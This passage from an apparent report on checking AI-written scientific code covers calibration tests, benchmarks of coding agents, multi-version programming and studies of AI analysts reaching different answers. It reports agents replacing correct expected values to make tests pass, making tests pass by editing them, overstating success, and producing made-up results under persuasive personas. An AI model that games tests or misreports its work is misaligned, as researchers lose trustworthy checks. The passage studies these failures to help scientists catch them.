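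If the assistant also wrote the simulation and used 0.01 there, the two parts would agree and the histogram would be flat. Modrák, Moon and colleagues explain in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) that the test shows only whether the simulation, the model and the algorithm match, and that a mismatch doesn't show which one is wrong. The researcher should therefore write the simulation from the analysis plan, or at least check its numbers against the plan.

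The mistake also has no effect when the standard deviation is 1, because the precision is then 1 as well. Many models use that value by default. A faulty conversion could pass every test and give wrong results only after somebody changed the prior.

### Code that ignores the data

Suppose a program returns 99 draws from the prior without using the patient data. The true effect also came from the prior, so its rank is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99. The histogram is flat, so the program passes. Modrák and colleagues cite several papers that treat this as an unavoidable weakness of the method.

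They show that the researcher can avoid it by ranking a quantity that depends on the data as well as on the unknown effect. They recommend the likelihood, which measures how probable the simulated data would be if a given effect were the true one. The researcher calculates the likelihood for the true effect and for each of the 99 draws, then ranks these likelihoods instead of the effects.

If the true effect is −12, for instance, the simulated patients will show a difference of about −12. Those data are quite probable under an effect of −12 but very improbable under most draws from a prior centred on zero. The true effect will therefore usually have one of the highest likelihoods, and its rank will be close to 99. With a correct program, the draws would also be close to −12 and the ranks would be spread evenly.

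In an example with three data points, Modrák and colleagues needed only a handful of simulations to detect a program that ignored all the data, and about 20 to reliably detect one that ignored just the first point. When the program ignored one of 20 data points, the likelihood of the whole dataset still showed only a small discrepancy after 1,000 simulations, but the likelihood of the ignored point alone revealed the problem fairly quickly.

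A researcher doesn't know in advance which data point a program might ignore, but counting mistakes often affect the first or last item in a list, so those are sensible to check. In a large dataset, leaving out one point may change the posterior too little to detect with any practical number of simulations. The omission would then usually have little effect on the scientific result too.

The likelihood also helps with models that have several unknown quantities. Modrák and colleagues tested a program that got each of two quantities right separately but ignored the correlation between them. The ranks of the individual quantities looked fine, but checking the likelihood quickly exposed the mistake. They prove that for any wrong posterior, some quantity would reveal the error, but constructing the one in their proof requires the correct posterior, which the researcher doesn't have. As anecdotal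 evidence, they report that they had trouble thinking of accidental mistakes that would get past a few well-chosen quantities in practice.

Simulation-based calibration requires a prior from which the researcher can simulate, so it doesn't work with the completely flat priors that some analysts use. It also doesn't test whether the model suits the real data, so the histogram will be flat even if real blood pressures don't follow the normal distribution used in the simulation. Modrák and colleagues advise researchers to combine it with checks that compare the fitted model with the real data.

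### A statistics package rewritten by an AI

One of the case studies that Li and colleagues collected used simulation-based calibration on AI-written code. Andrew Bai of the University of Chicago and Andrew Ho of OpenAI had GPT-5.2 rewrite the R package bayesm in Rust, a faster language. The package is for Bayesian models and is popular in marketing research. They gave GPT-5.2 little guidance, often just telling it to continue.

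Bai and Ho could compare the new code with the old for the existing functions. They required each posterior mean to be within a quarter of a standard deviation of the original's, and it was in all their comparisons. They then had the AI add two faster sampling methods that the original package lacked, and these contained two mistakes.

In one, the AI wrote a function that returned 1 divided by the variance instead of the variance, a mistake much like the one in the JAGS example. The sampling methods use the variance as a measure of how wide the posterior is for each unknown quantity, so that they can take large steps where it is wide and small steps where it is narrow. In one model, the sampler barely moved along the quantity with the widest posterior, and standard diagnostics showed that it had not converged. Another model passed its tests despite the same mistake, because the posterior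 was similarly wide for all its quantities.

Simulation-based calibration revealed the other mistake, which was in how one method chose its path from one draw to the next. The mistake had not shown up in the comparison of averages because it affected a covariance, which describes how consumers' preferences vary together. The histogram for that covariance sloped before the correction and was about flat afterward. Bai and Ho eventually ran 500 to 1,000 simulations for each model, and all the corrected methods passed.

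They also had the AI add features from a related package, bayesm.HART. The new version's predictions had a correlation of 0.991 with the original's, but 11 of the 14 coefficients were outside the permitted range. Comparing the new version with the original package revealed that the AI had used one fixed number for a setting that the original adjusts to suit each coefficient.

This is a single project, reported by the people who did it. OpenAI also makes the model they used. Still, the mistakes are well documented, and they suggest that agreement on averages is a weak test of new statistical methods. Bai and Ho suspect that newer models would need less supervision, but that doesn't tell us whether those models would make fewer mistakes of this kind.

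### Who should write the tests

An agent can write the code for any of these tests in minutes, which removes much of the work that has put scientists off testing. But the agent should not also decide the right answer, or it may write another test like the one that required 800 rows. *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (Bridgeford, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) advises researchers to specify the tests before they ask for the code, including the inputs, the expected outputs and what should happen in unusual cases.

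For the patient script, such a specification might require significant results in about 5% of simulated studies that have no effect and four laboratory rows per patient. A script designed to use one row per visit would fail this test, however confident the agent was in that design.

Bridgeford and colleagues warn that AI models often make tests pass by changing the tests instead of solving the problem. They use the term "paper tests" for tests that pass on made-up values or dummy functions and never run the real code. A planted-data test could easily become a paper test if the agent replaced the join with a ready-made table of 200 patients to keep the test simple. A researcher can guard against this with mutation testing, by introducing the duplicated rows on purpose and checking that the test fails.

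Bridgeford and colleagues do recommend asking AI to help find missing tests. It is good at suggesting extreme values, malformed inputs and other cases that a person might forget. For the patient script, it might suggest testing a patient with no laboratory results, or two patients with the same number. The researcher can then decide the right answer in each case. They also suggest asking the AI, whenever somebody finds a bug, for a test that would catch it if it returned.

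They also tell researchers to be sceptical when an AI claims success, and to test the result independently. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' case studies, contributors to seven of the eight projects judged for themselves whether the work was finished, because the agents' assessments were not reliable. In one project, an agent trying to speed up a program for assembling genomes suggested giving the program's data structures a fixed size that suited the small test dataset. The researcher kept separate data for the final evaluation, which is a good precaution with known-answer tests too.

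Bridgeford and colleagues based the ten rules on their experience, not on an experiment that measured how many more mistakes researchers catch by following them. The rules are also meant for software that people will use more than once, which leaves out many analysis scripts that a researcher may run for only one paper. Few of the scientists in the 2025 survey mentioned automated tests even for code they relied on, and a full set of tests may be too much to ask for a forty-line script. But shuffling the treatment labels 100 times takes only a few more lines of code and a couple of minutes, and it would have caught the duplicated patients.

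## Benchmarks: how often AI-written scientific code is wrong and how well AI tests it

Somebody has to decide the right answer for a known-answer test, and scientists would save much more time if an AI could do that too. Whether they can hand over the checking depends on how often AI-written scientific code is wrong and how often an AI detects the errors. Benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with known correct results, can measure both.

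### Seventeen engineering problems

In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) gave 15 AI models 17 tasks that involve the finite element method. Engineers use this method to divide an object, such as a metal plate, into small pieces and calculate how each one moves under a load. Each task was to write one Python function, with its equations, inputs and outputs specified exactly. The researchers ran each function on fixed inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

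Each model attempted every task five times, without being able to run its code. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, wrote a correct function in 87.1% of its attempts, and the worst, DeepSeek V4 Flash, in 32.9%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both reached 82.4%. The tasks varied widely in difficulty. Fourteen of the 15 models solved one task every time, while all the models together solved another in only 4 of 75 attempts.

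The researchers also ran six of the models as agents, which usually helped. DeepSeek's success rate doubled to 65.9% with a simple agent program they had built. But on one task, GPT-5.6 Luna went from five correct attempts to none when it ran in OpenHands, a more elaborate agent program.

### Right once or right every time

When Claude Opus 5 worked as an agent in the simple program, it had a 96.5% chance of solving a task at least once in three attempts, but only a 77.1% chance of solving it all three times.

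Hamdi and colleagues calculated these figures from five attempts at each task. If a model solves a task in three of the five, for example, there are ten ways to pick three attempts. Only two attempts are wrong, so every group of three includes a correct one, and the estimated chance of at least one success in three attempts is 100%. Just one of the ten groups consists entirely of correct attempts, so the estimated chance of three successes is 10%.

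The higher figure is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt is right. A reference program makes that easy, but a scientist who had one would probably not need the new code. The lower figure measures consistency, which matters more to a laboratory that will use the same agent repeatedly.

A scientist without a reference program could still run the agent three times and compare the results. For Claude Opus 5, about 19% of cases would include both right and wrong attempts, and the scientist could tell from the disagreement that something was wrong. In another 3.5%, all three attempts would be wrong, and comparing them would not reveal the error if the agent had made the same mistake each time.

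### How wrong code passed the agents' own tests

The agents had instructions to test their code before submitting it, but 249 runs still produced wrong code. Hamdi and colleagues looked for weaknesses in how the agents had checked the code in these runs. A single run could have more than one weakness.

| Weakness | Share of the 249 runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests covered too few cases | 73.1% | The agent tested only a perfect cube, and the code failed on distorted shapes |
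| Agent relied on general consistency checks | 70.3% | The agent took the symmetry of a matrix as evidence that the formulas were right |
| Tests shared an error with the code | 28.5% | The agent misread a material property in both the code and the expected results |
| Agent explained away a failure or changed the test | 12.0% | The agent replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output |
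| Agent changed the code after testing it | 6.0% | The agent altered a formula and submitted the new version untested |
| Tests were too lenient | 4.4% | The permitted error was larger than the expected movement, so an answer of zero would pass |

In more than a quarter of these runs, the tests repeated the code's mistake, as in the test that required 800 rows. The two most common weaknesses are easier to correct. An engineer who knows that real parts are rarely perfect cubes doesn't need to read any code to tell the agent to test distorted shapes.

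These percentages do not show that limited testing caused the failures, because the researchers did not examine the successful runs in the same way. The agents in those runs may have tested just as little but written better code. The percentages also rely on AI models' classifications of the runs. Three models agreed completely on only 104 of the 249 runs, and a fourth decided the rest.

In a separate trial, the 15 models wrote tests for the same tasks. A test counted as successful if it accepted the reference program and rejected programs with known faults. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 82.6%. Claude Fable 5.1, the best at writing the code, scored 49.9%. GPT-5.6 Luna came third at 74.3%, although barely half of its own functions were correct. The model that writes the best code therefore won't necessarily write the best tests.

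### Mistakes that agents build on

Research code often grows in stages, so an early mistake can spoil everything that comes later. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ordinary software. The researchers gave ten agents 73 tasks. In each task, the agent built one feature and then extended it in one or more stages. The agents could write their own tests but never learned whether their code had passed the researchers' hidden tests.

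Agents passed the first stage 62.7% of the time, but the finished feature worked in only 28.5% of cases. For the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 83.6% and 49.3%. Agents got a stage's new behaviour right 70.2% of the time after passing the previous stage and 22.6% of the time after failing it. The gap was nearly as large when the researchers controlled for difficulty by comparing agents on the same stage of the same task.

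The agents did not notice the earlier mistake in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those, so their main difficulty was finding mistakes.

The agents' own tests were little help. When an agent's last test passed, its code was still wrong 47.3% of the time, compared with 49.6% for all stages. This comparison understates the value of testing, because agents may already have corrected mistakes that earlier tests revealed. But in 321 of the 367 stages where the last test failed, the agent blamed an unrelated or older problem, and in only 23 of those 321 had it checked by running the test on the original code.

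Wang and colleagues deliberately removed human checking between stages. A scientist who tests the data-cleaning script before asking for the regression should avoid some of the mistakes carried over from earlier stages.

### Running the same model again

In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) had four models try to fix 50 real software bugs, five times each. GPT-5 submitted a fix every time, but only 44% of its fixes passed the project's tests. On 19 of the bugs, all five of its fixes were wrong.

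Wrong fixes to the same bug had similar text, with an average overlap of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.01 for fixes to different bugs. Mehta concludes that the model kept repeating the same misunderstanding. But two attempts at one bug will usually edit the same part of a program even if their mistakes differ, so this comparison exaggerates the similarity. Better evidence is that eight of the bugs were never fixed by any of the four models, all of which are now old. This suggests that some bug reports mislead most models, though a few of those eight bugs may have had faulty tests. GPT-5's success rate stayed at 44% when it was told to write a failing test before editing the code.

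*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of repetition in a medical analysis. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the data from a published study of 7,802 eyes with macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. In nine runs, the model received only the aims, then wrote and carried out its own analysis plan. The analysis of one outcome should have included 5,978 eyes, but seven of the nine runs included 5,794, so a scientist who trusted the majority would have chosen the wrong number.

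At least six of those seven runs made the same mistake at a boundary, like writing "less than 70" instead of "70 or less". The aims came from the published abstract, so they may not have made the boundary clear. When Wu and colleagues supplied a detailed plan instead, seven of the eight runs that finished had the right number of eyes.

But the plan also said to leave the number of injections out of the main regression and explained why, and the model usually included it anyway. In four of the eight runs, the hazard ratio linking better initial eyesight to reaching good vision was between 1.22 and 1.26, instead of 1.43. The model made this mistake even in a run where it had written the exclusion into its own plan. A supervisor who approved the plan would still have needed to read the formula in the code to catch the mistake.

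The published analysis treated every eye as independent, even though two eyes can belong to the same patient. This can make the evidence look stronger than it is, as in the script that counted every patient four times. The model's analyses had the same flaw, so comparing them with the published results would not have exposed it. The model also did not test the regression's assumptions in any of the original runs, but it did so in 17 of 18 runs when the researchers explicitly asked.

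### Whether another developer's model is an independent check

Long before AI could program, engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program and choosing each output by majority vote. This works very well if the programs fail independently. If each of two programs fails on one input in 1,000, both should fail on only one in a million.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption with 27 students at two universities, who each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had passed 200 tests, and 23 of them then succeeded on more than 99.9% of a million new ones. But on 1,255 of the million, at least two programs failed. Going by the paper's test statistic, this would have happened about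 126 times if the programs had failed independently.

The students had not copied from one another, and the shared faults occurred across both universities. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson suggest that ordinary testing may remove one-off slips but leave the mistakes that many people make. They caution that the result comes from one problem and fairly short programs.

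Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. It used 23 models in five agent systems to write the program in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. On the million new tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

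Many programs had the same fault in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points, when they should have calculated the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them can be far larger than the smallest one that contains them.

These results help show that disagreement between two models is a valuable warning, but that agreement is much weaker evidence that both are right. The researchers could compare 907 pairs of programs from different agent systems, most of which used models from different developers. In 749 pairs, at least one program never failed, so comparing the two would have exposed every failure of the other. Both programs had a fault in the remaining 158 pairs, and in 87 of these (55%, or about 10% of all pairs) they failed on exactly the same inputs.

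Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst trios still failed 419 times.

Scientists can also have the second model test the first one's program instead of writing its own. Hamdi and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write the code and Claude Fable 5.1 test it. The tester wrote tests from the specification and decided when the program was ready. It could run the program but not read its code. The chance of three successes in three attempts was 88.8%, the highest in the study. With the roles reversed, it was 84.7%.

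In one reversed run, Claude's first program matched a known exact solution almost perfectly. GPT then tested other loads and shapes. In one test, it shifted every point on the object's edge by the same amount, which should have moved an interior point by that amount too. The interior point moved by the wrong distance, and Claude traced the fault to an incorrect derivative.

The researchers call this trial exploratory, and it does not show how much the separate tester contributed. The 77.1% score is for a different model, Claude Opus 5. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had scored 79.4% and 68.8% alone, but they could not run their code. The researchers did not test either model as a single agent, or pair a coder with a tester from the same developer. The testers also approved 16 wrong programs out of 170.

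A second model is least independent when the request is unclear, because both models receive the same request. Much of their training data may also be the same. In the particle physics project that Schwartz supervised, models from three developers sometimes missed the same terms.

### Checks based on mathematics and physics

A check can be more independent if it relies on a law that every correct simulation must obey. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) describes a system that applies such checks automatically. Before a simulation runs, the Judge Agent checks, for example, that the units are consistent and the numerical method is stable. Afterwards, it checks whether quantities such as mass stayed constant and whether any values are physically impossible.

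One task was to reconstruct an image from a medical scan. Without the Judge Agent, the program processed the scan as if the scanner had turned 360 degrees, when it had turned only 180. The image had doubled edges and more than 5,000 negative values, which are impossible in such an image.

Yang tested the system on 134 problems. With no checks, it gave a wrong answer without warning on 56 of them (42%). The checks before the run caught 48 of these failures and the checks afterwards caught another six, leaving two, or 1.5% of all the problems. Both involved points where a tiny change in conditions leads to a different outcome, such as a column that may buckle to either side.

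The 72 problems that came from 12 outside scientists are better evidence of a typical error rate than the 42%, which also covers 50 problems designed to break the system and 12 used to develop it. On those 72, the Judge Agent raised the success rate from 53% to 89%. The system gave a wrong answer to only one, and in most of its other failures it rejected the problem or ran out of memory. A scientist can deal with a rejection much more easily than with a silent failure.

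Yang, the study's only author, works for the company developing the system, which the paper acknowledges as a significant conflict of interest. An independent coordinator managed the 72 outside problems, but nobody compared the system with a human expert making the same checks. An AI also writes the specification that the Judge Agent uses, so a simulation could pass every check and still solve a different problem from the one the scientist meant. Checks based on physical laws can miss large errors too. In Claude's graphene simulation, mass balanced almost perfectly although the graphene grew about 200 times too fast.

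Data analysis has fewer universal laws, but some coding practices are wrong in almost any study. *scicode-lint* (2026) describes a tool that uses a small AI model to search Python code for 66 kinds of mistake that produce believable results. In one published program, it found that the code never used a setting meant to make random choices repeatable. But the tool cannot determine whether a particular study's table should have one row per patient or one per visit.

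### How benchmark tasks differ from research

The finite element tasks specified exactly what the code should do, including the order of the numbers in the output and when the function should report an error. Scientists rarely write such exact instructions. A benchmark version of the patient script would probably state that each patient must appear exactly once, and a good agent would then probably get it right. In the eye study, the number of eyes was wrong in seven of nine runs with only the aims, but in one of eight with a full plan. In PRBench, where agents worked from whole physics papers, none fully reproduced the results. Success rates on exactly specified tasks may therefore overstate how well agents handle ordinary requests.

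Other differences between benchmarks and laboratory work could make the benchmark results too pessimistic. Researchers choose benchmark tasks that are hard enough to distinguish between models, while many laboratory scripts are routine. An agent in a benchmark also has nobody to answer its questions or point out that a result looks odd.

Benchmarks also have a reference answer, which a laboratory usually lacks. A laboratory could still measure how often the agent makes errors in its work by having the agent redo old analyses that people have checked carefully, with instructions as brief as the ones its members normally write.

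Wu and colleagues recommend that researchers use their own unpublished data for such evaluations, because published results may be in a model's training data. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 about the published paper, it gave the correct figure of 5,978 eyes from memory, even though its code had produced 5,794.

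## Repeated-analysis studies: AI analysts that disagree about the same data

A benchmark can mark code right or wrong because somebody has already settled the answer. In real data analysis, careful and competent people often reach different answers because they make different analytic choices, meaning defensible decisions that can change the result, such as which cases to exclude. Researchers have given the same data and question to many AI agents, or to one AI model many times, to see how much the answers differ.

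### The human precedent

In 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same football data and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ran from 0.89 to 2.93, according to *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026). An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, so in the lowest estimate players with darker skin had slightly lower odds of a red card than players with lighter skin, and in the highest they had nearly three times the odds.

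A larger study gave 164 finance teams the same 720 million trades in European stock-index futures and six hypotheses to test. The teams' estimates differed by about as much as the standard error of a single team's estimate. Anyone who relied on the margin of error in one team's paper would therefore have thought the answer more certain than it was. The study took about 27 person-years of work, so few fields could repeat it.

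### The same instructions, different results

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, gave six AI models 12 years of data on government appointments in New Brunswick, Canada, and a task suited to a junior analyst. The models had to write code that combined the yearly files, identified who had been reappointed and tested whether the reappointment rate was related to the number of appointments. The researchers ran the task 480 times, usually ten times for each combination of model, instructions and settings.

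Results differed between runs with identical settings, even at a temperature of zero, which gives the least variation. Most runs matched a human analyst's finding of no significant relationship, but a few could have led a researcher to report one. The differences came mainly from data preparation, such as how the code sorted records and handled missing department names. Some code also left out whole files, which looks more like a mistake than a choice, so the study measured differences from both. Unlike an agent, the models could not run their code and revise it.

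Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, ran 150 Claude Code agents on ten years of trading data for a fund that tracks the American stock market. One of the six questions was whether daily trading volume had changed. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found that it grew by about 6.1% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found a fall of about 4.6% a year. Both can be right because the fund's price roughly doubled over the period, so fewer shares could be worth more money.

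Agents that chose the same measure of volume agreed closely. The middle half of the estimates spanned 0.25 percentage points among agents that measured it in dollars and 0.11 among those that measured it in shares, compared with 10.7 among all 150 agents. The disagreement came from the question, which left "volume" undefined, so it doesn't show that any agent's code was wrong.

The agents' choices also depended on which model they ran. To measure the market's efficiency, 87% of the agents running Sonnet 4.6 used one family of statistics, and all those running Opus 4.6 used another. A scientist who picks an assistant because it is cheaper may unknowingly influence how the data are analyzed.

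### Correct code that rests on an unnoticed choice

Suppose that 20 of the 100 treated patients in the blood-pressure study stopped taking their pills. An analyst can keep them in the treated group, which measures the effect of prescribing the treatment, or leave them out to try to measure the effect of taking it. Suppose also that average blood pressure is 5 points lower in the patients who kept taking the pills than in the untreated group, that the patients who stopped are no different from the untreated group, and that the standard deviation is 15. Keeping all 100 treated patients gives a difference of 4 points and a p-value of about 0.06. Leaving out the 20 gives a difference of 5 points and a p-value of about 0.03.

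An agent can make this choice in one line that filters the table. The line works as the agent intended, and either version of the script could pass the test with shuffled treatment labels. Verifying the code can't show which version is right, because that depends on the researcher's question. But if the researcher never notices the line, nobody who understands the study has made the decision.

The agent's written report may not reveal it either. Balaji and colleagues compared code with reports for 204 AI analyses of the football data and a small number of human ones. About 7% to 9% of the choices in the code appeared nowhere in the report. An AI identified the choices, so these figures are approximate. In the AI analyses, how a run calculated standard errors was the choice most strongly related to whether it supported the hypothesis, and many readers would skip that technical detail.

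Published papers leave out choices too. In *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues asked agents to reproduce 72 coefficients from a study of immigration and support for social policy. Working from the published methods, Claude Code got the direction and significance right for 69% of the coefficients and Codex for 78%, but they almost never matched the exact numbers. Among other things, the original paper had not explained how it handled the value 999,996, which one survey used for people who gave no answer about their income, the same problem as with the blood pressures of 999. The agents' guesses about the missing details were all defensible, but they differed from run to run, and the number of people in the analysis varied by up to about 1,000.

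### Whether the analyst's opinions matter

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) tested whether a user can steer an agent towards a conclusion. The study used four models and three datasets, including the football data and the data from METR's trial with experienced developers. Each agent had one of five personas, which ranged from a sceptic to an analyst told to find as much support for the hypothesis as possible. A separate AI auditor read the record of each run and rejected runs with serious faults, such as made-up results. It passed 67% of the 4,946 runs.

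The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the two extreme personas, depending on the dataset. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the most determined persona and 23% of the neutral runs, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Just telling the agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

Opinions alone had a larger effect in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026). The paper builds on an earlier study in which human teams analysed the same survey data on whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. In 42 of those teams, the researchers had a stated view on immigration. Teams tended to find that immigration increased support if they favoured it and reduced support if they opposed it. The average gap between the two groups was 2.8 percentage points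 of welfare support for each percentage-point rise in the immigrant share of the population.

Miao and colleagues gave each AI agent one of the two opinions and told it to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds, then chose one to report. The gap between the two groups of agents was 0.020, about 72% of the human gap.

The gap was close to zero in the first round and grew as the agents decided what to try next. In one pair of runs, two agents with opposite opinions saw almost the same negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent took them as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted the estimates, and adjusted for those differences. Either response could be reasonable, but an agent that questions only unwelcome results will move towards results that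 fit its opinion. When the researchers scrambled the data so that immigration had no real connection with welfare attitudes, a gap of 0.008 remained.

Across this question and three others, an AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of 160 reports. Human experts rated a sample of 40 reports, and a majority of each report's raters passed it in 78% of cases. The AI reviewer and the human majority disagreed on 12 of the 40. All the reviewers saw a summary of the method but not the code, so their approval is weak evidence that the code was correct.

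Alizadeh and colleagues ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on the same immigration question, using newer models, and also tried giving the agents prior opinions. The opinions had much less effect than in Miao and colleagues' study, changing some of the methods but hardly affecting the estimates or conclusions. An explicit instruction to confirm the hypothesis changed Claude Code's conclusions much more than its estimates, and had little effect on Codex. The two studies may differ because the models differ, or because Miao and colleagues made each agent pick a single result out of 100, which gives an opinion more opportunity to influence the result. Nobody has tested these explanations. It makes sense for a scientist to read an agent's estimates before its conclusion, and to be more careful about asking it to find support for a hypothesis than about mentioning what they expect.

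### Picking the welcome result

A researcher can also get a preferred answer by running a neutral agent repeatedly. Suppose a treatment has no effect and each analysis has a 5% chance of finding a statistically significant one. If 20 analyses were independent, the chance that at least one would be significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Analyses of the same data are not independent, so the chance is lower, but can still be well above 5%. A run in the experiment by Miao and colleagues took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so 20 would cost about $34. The researcher could then publish only the preferred run, with clean, working code.

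This can happen without any intention to cheat. A scientist may ask the agent to look for mistakes when a result is surprising but accept an expected one immediately. Every mistake the agent corrects may be real, but the mistakes that support the scientist's view stay in the code.

### Why agreement is not proof

If separate runs agree, the result at least did not depend on the luck of a single run. But the runs may all have made the same mistake, as when seven of nine runs in the eye-disease study included the same wrong number of eyes. They may also have made the same debatable choice. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) tested 35 agents running on OpenAI's Codex models, and all but one measured trading volume in shares. A laboratory that used only Codex would have had very little sign that the answer depended on the measure. The paper also presents their 150-agent experiment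 again as a pilot, which should not count as a second study.

In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) compared 158 runs of GPT-5.2 with the 164 human finance teams. For five of the six hypotheses, the middle 80% of estimates covered a narrower range for the AI than for the human teams. But on the more complicated questions, the typical AI estimate differed from the typical human one. The AI mostly fitted a straight-line trend and rarely removed outliers, whereas the human teams' methods varied more. It had only a description of the confidential data, so it could not have seen an outlier before writing its code. Huang and colleagues use "errors" to mean departures from what people did, and they take no position on who was right.

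Agents can also come to agree by copying. In their 150-agent experiment, Gao and Xiao gave each agent written comments from two AI reviewers. In response, 42% of the agents revised at least one measure, but the spread of estimates hardly moved because their changes went in different directions. The researchers then showed every agent the five top-rated reports. On the question of how much trades move prices, the share of agents using the most popular measure rose from 56% to 99%, and the spread fell by 80%.

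The agents do not seem to have worked out which measure of trading volume was better. The top-rated reports disagreed about which to use, and 78 of the 90 agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. On market efficiency, the spread of estimates more than doubled because agents copied a new measure inconsistently. Gao and Xiao conclude that the final estimates were no more "correct" than the first ones. A laboratory that shows its agents a model answer should expect their results to resemble one another afterwards, whether or not the model answer is right.

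One way to test agreement is to check whether it persists when the data contain no real relationships. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) had an OpenAI agent answer a yes-or-no question about each of 11 datasets, on a scale from 0 for a firm no to 100 for a firm yes. The agent did this 100 times with the real data and 100 times after the researchers had shuffled every column separately, which removes any real relationship between them. The researchers also varied things that should not matter, such as column names.

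For five datasets, the agent leaned towards yes on the real data and gave clearly different answers on the shuffled data. For another five, its average answer was no. For the last, on student–teacher ratios, it leaned slightly towards yes, but its answers overlapped too much with its answers on the shuffled data. Rewolinski and colleagues therefore say that a yes is not well supported in six of the 11 datasets. The agent mostly said no to five of those six, so this finding doesn't imply that it was usually wrong about them, but a single run could have produced a yes for any of the 11.

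The agent sometimes answered yes on shuffled data because it misunderstood statistical significance, or because it tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value. Asking an agent how stable a result was did not help much. A supervising agent predicted how often a repeat would give a more positive answer, but its predictions had a correlation of only 0.34 with the actual frequency on real data, and 0.18 on shuffled data.

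### Running many analyses and reporting the spread

Several of these researchers recommend that scientists run many analyses and report all the results, a practice known as multiverse analysis. This used to take too much work for most laboratories, but AI has made it cheap. For about $100, Miao and colleagues produced more than 4,000 analyses of the immigration question that passed review. The middle 95% of the estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average analysis's confidence interval, so the choice of analysis added more uncertainty than the sampling of people.

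Repeated runs can also support a published result. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one of the human teams that had analyzed the football data and let them decide whatever the team had left unstated. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, which suggests the missing details had not mattered much.

In their later paper, Gao and Xiao applied a more systematic version of this method to ten published studies from a management journal. One agent listed the choices each study could have made, another decided which were valid before anyone had seen the results, and a third ran the combinations. The agents reproduced the original estimates for all ten studies. But the share of valid analyses that gave a significant effect in the published direction ranged from 0% to 78%, and the papers often didn't mention the choices that mattered most. One paper reported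 that its results did not change after adjusting for the treatment having been applied to whole groups, but with that adjustment, every main result lost significance on the paper's own data.

The share of analyses that support a conclusion is not the probability that it is true. In another of the ten studies, 47% of the analyses supported the published result, but 90 of those 91 analyses also found an "effect" before the treatment had happened, which raises serious doubts about them.

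Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, which measures how unusual a reported result is among all the analyses that passed review. A result with an m-value below 0.05 is in the most extreme 5%. In the immigration study, 13.5% of the human analyses were that extreme, which the researchers consider consistent with selective reporting. But an analysis may also be unusual because it is better than the others. If 95 of 100 agents counted every patient four times because they joined the patient tables wrongly, the five correct results could look like outliers.

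The spread also depends on which analysis choices the agents propose. When Gao and Xiao repeated their assessment with a model from another company, the overall verdict was the same for six of the ten studies. For one of the others, 46% of the second model's analyses supported the published conclusion, compared with 10% of the first model's, because the second model never proposed an adjustment for an existing trend. Using models from more than one company should make such omissions less likely, though all of them may omit something that only a specialist would consider.

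Someone also has to interpret the results, and Balaji and colleagues argue that this is now the bottleneck, rather than producing the analyses. The most useful step is probably to find the choice that makes the results differ, as with dollars and shares, and have a scientist decide which option fits the question. That takes much less time than reading hundreds of scripts. It may also take only a few runs, because five were enough to classify most of the datasets in the study by Rewolinski and colleagues, although the three least clear-cut needed far more.

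The scientist should choose the main analysis and the number of runs before seeing any results, and then report every run, to avoid picking the result they hoped for. If they notice a choice only after seeing the results, a colleague who doesn't know what result each option gives could make it. For the 20 patients who stopped taking their pills, the colleague would need to know whether the study is about prescribing the treatment or taking it, but shouldn't be told that one option gives a p-value of 0.06 and the other 0.03.

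## Records and policies: disclosing and reproducing analyses written with AI

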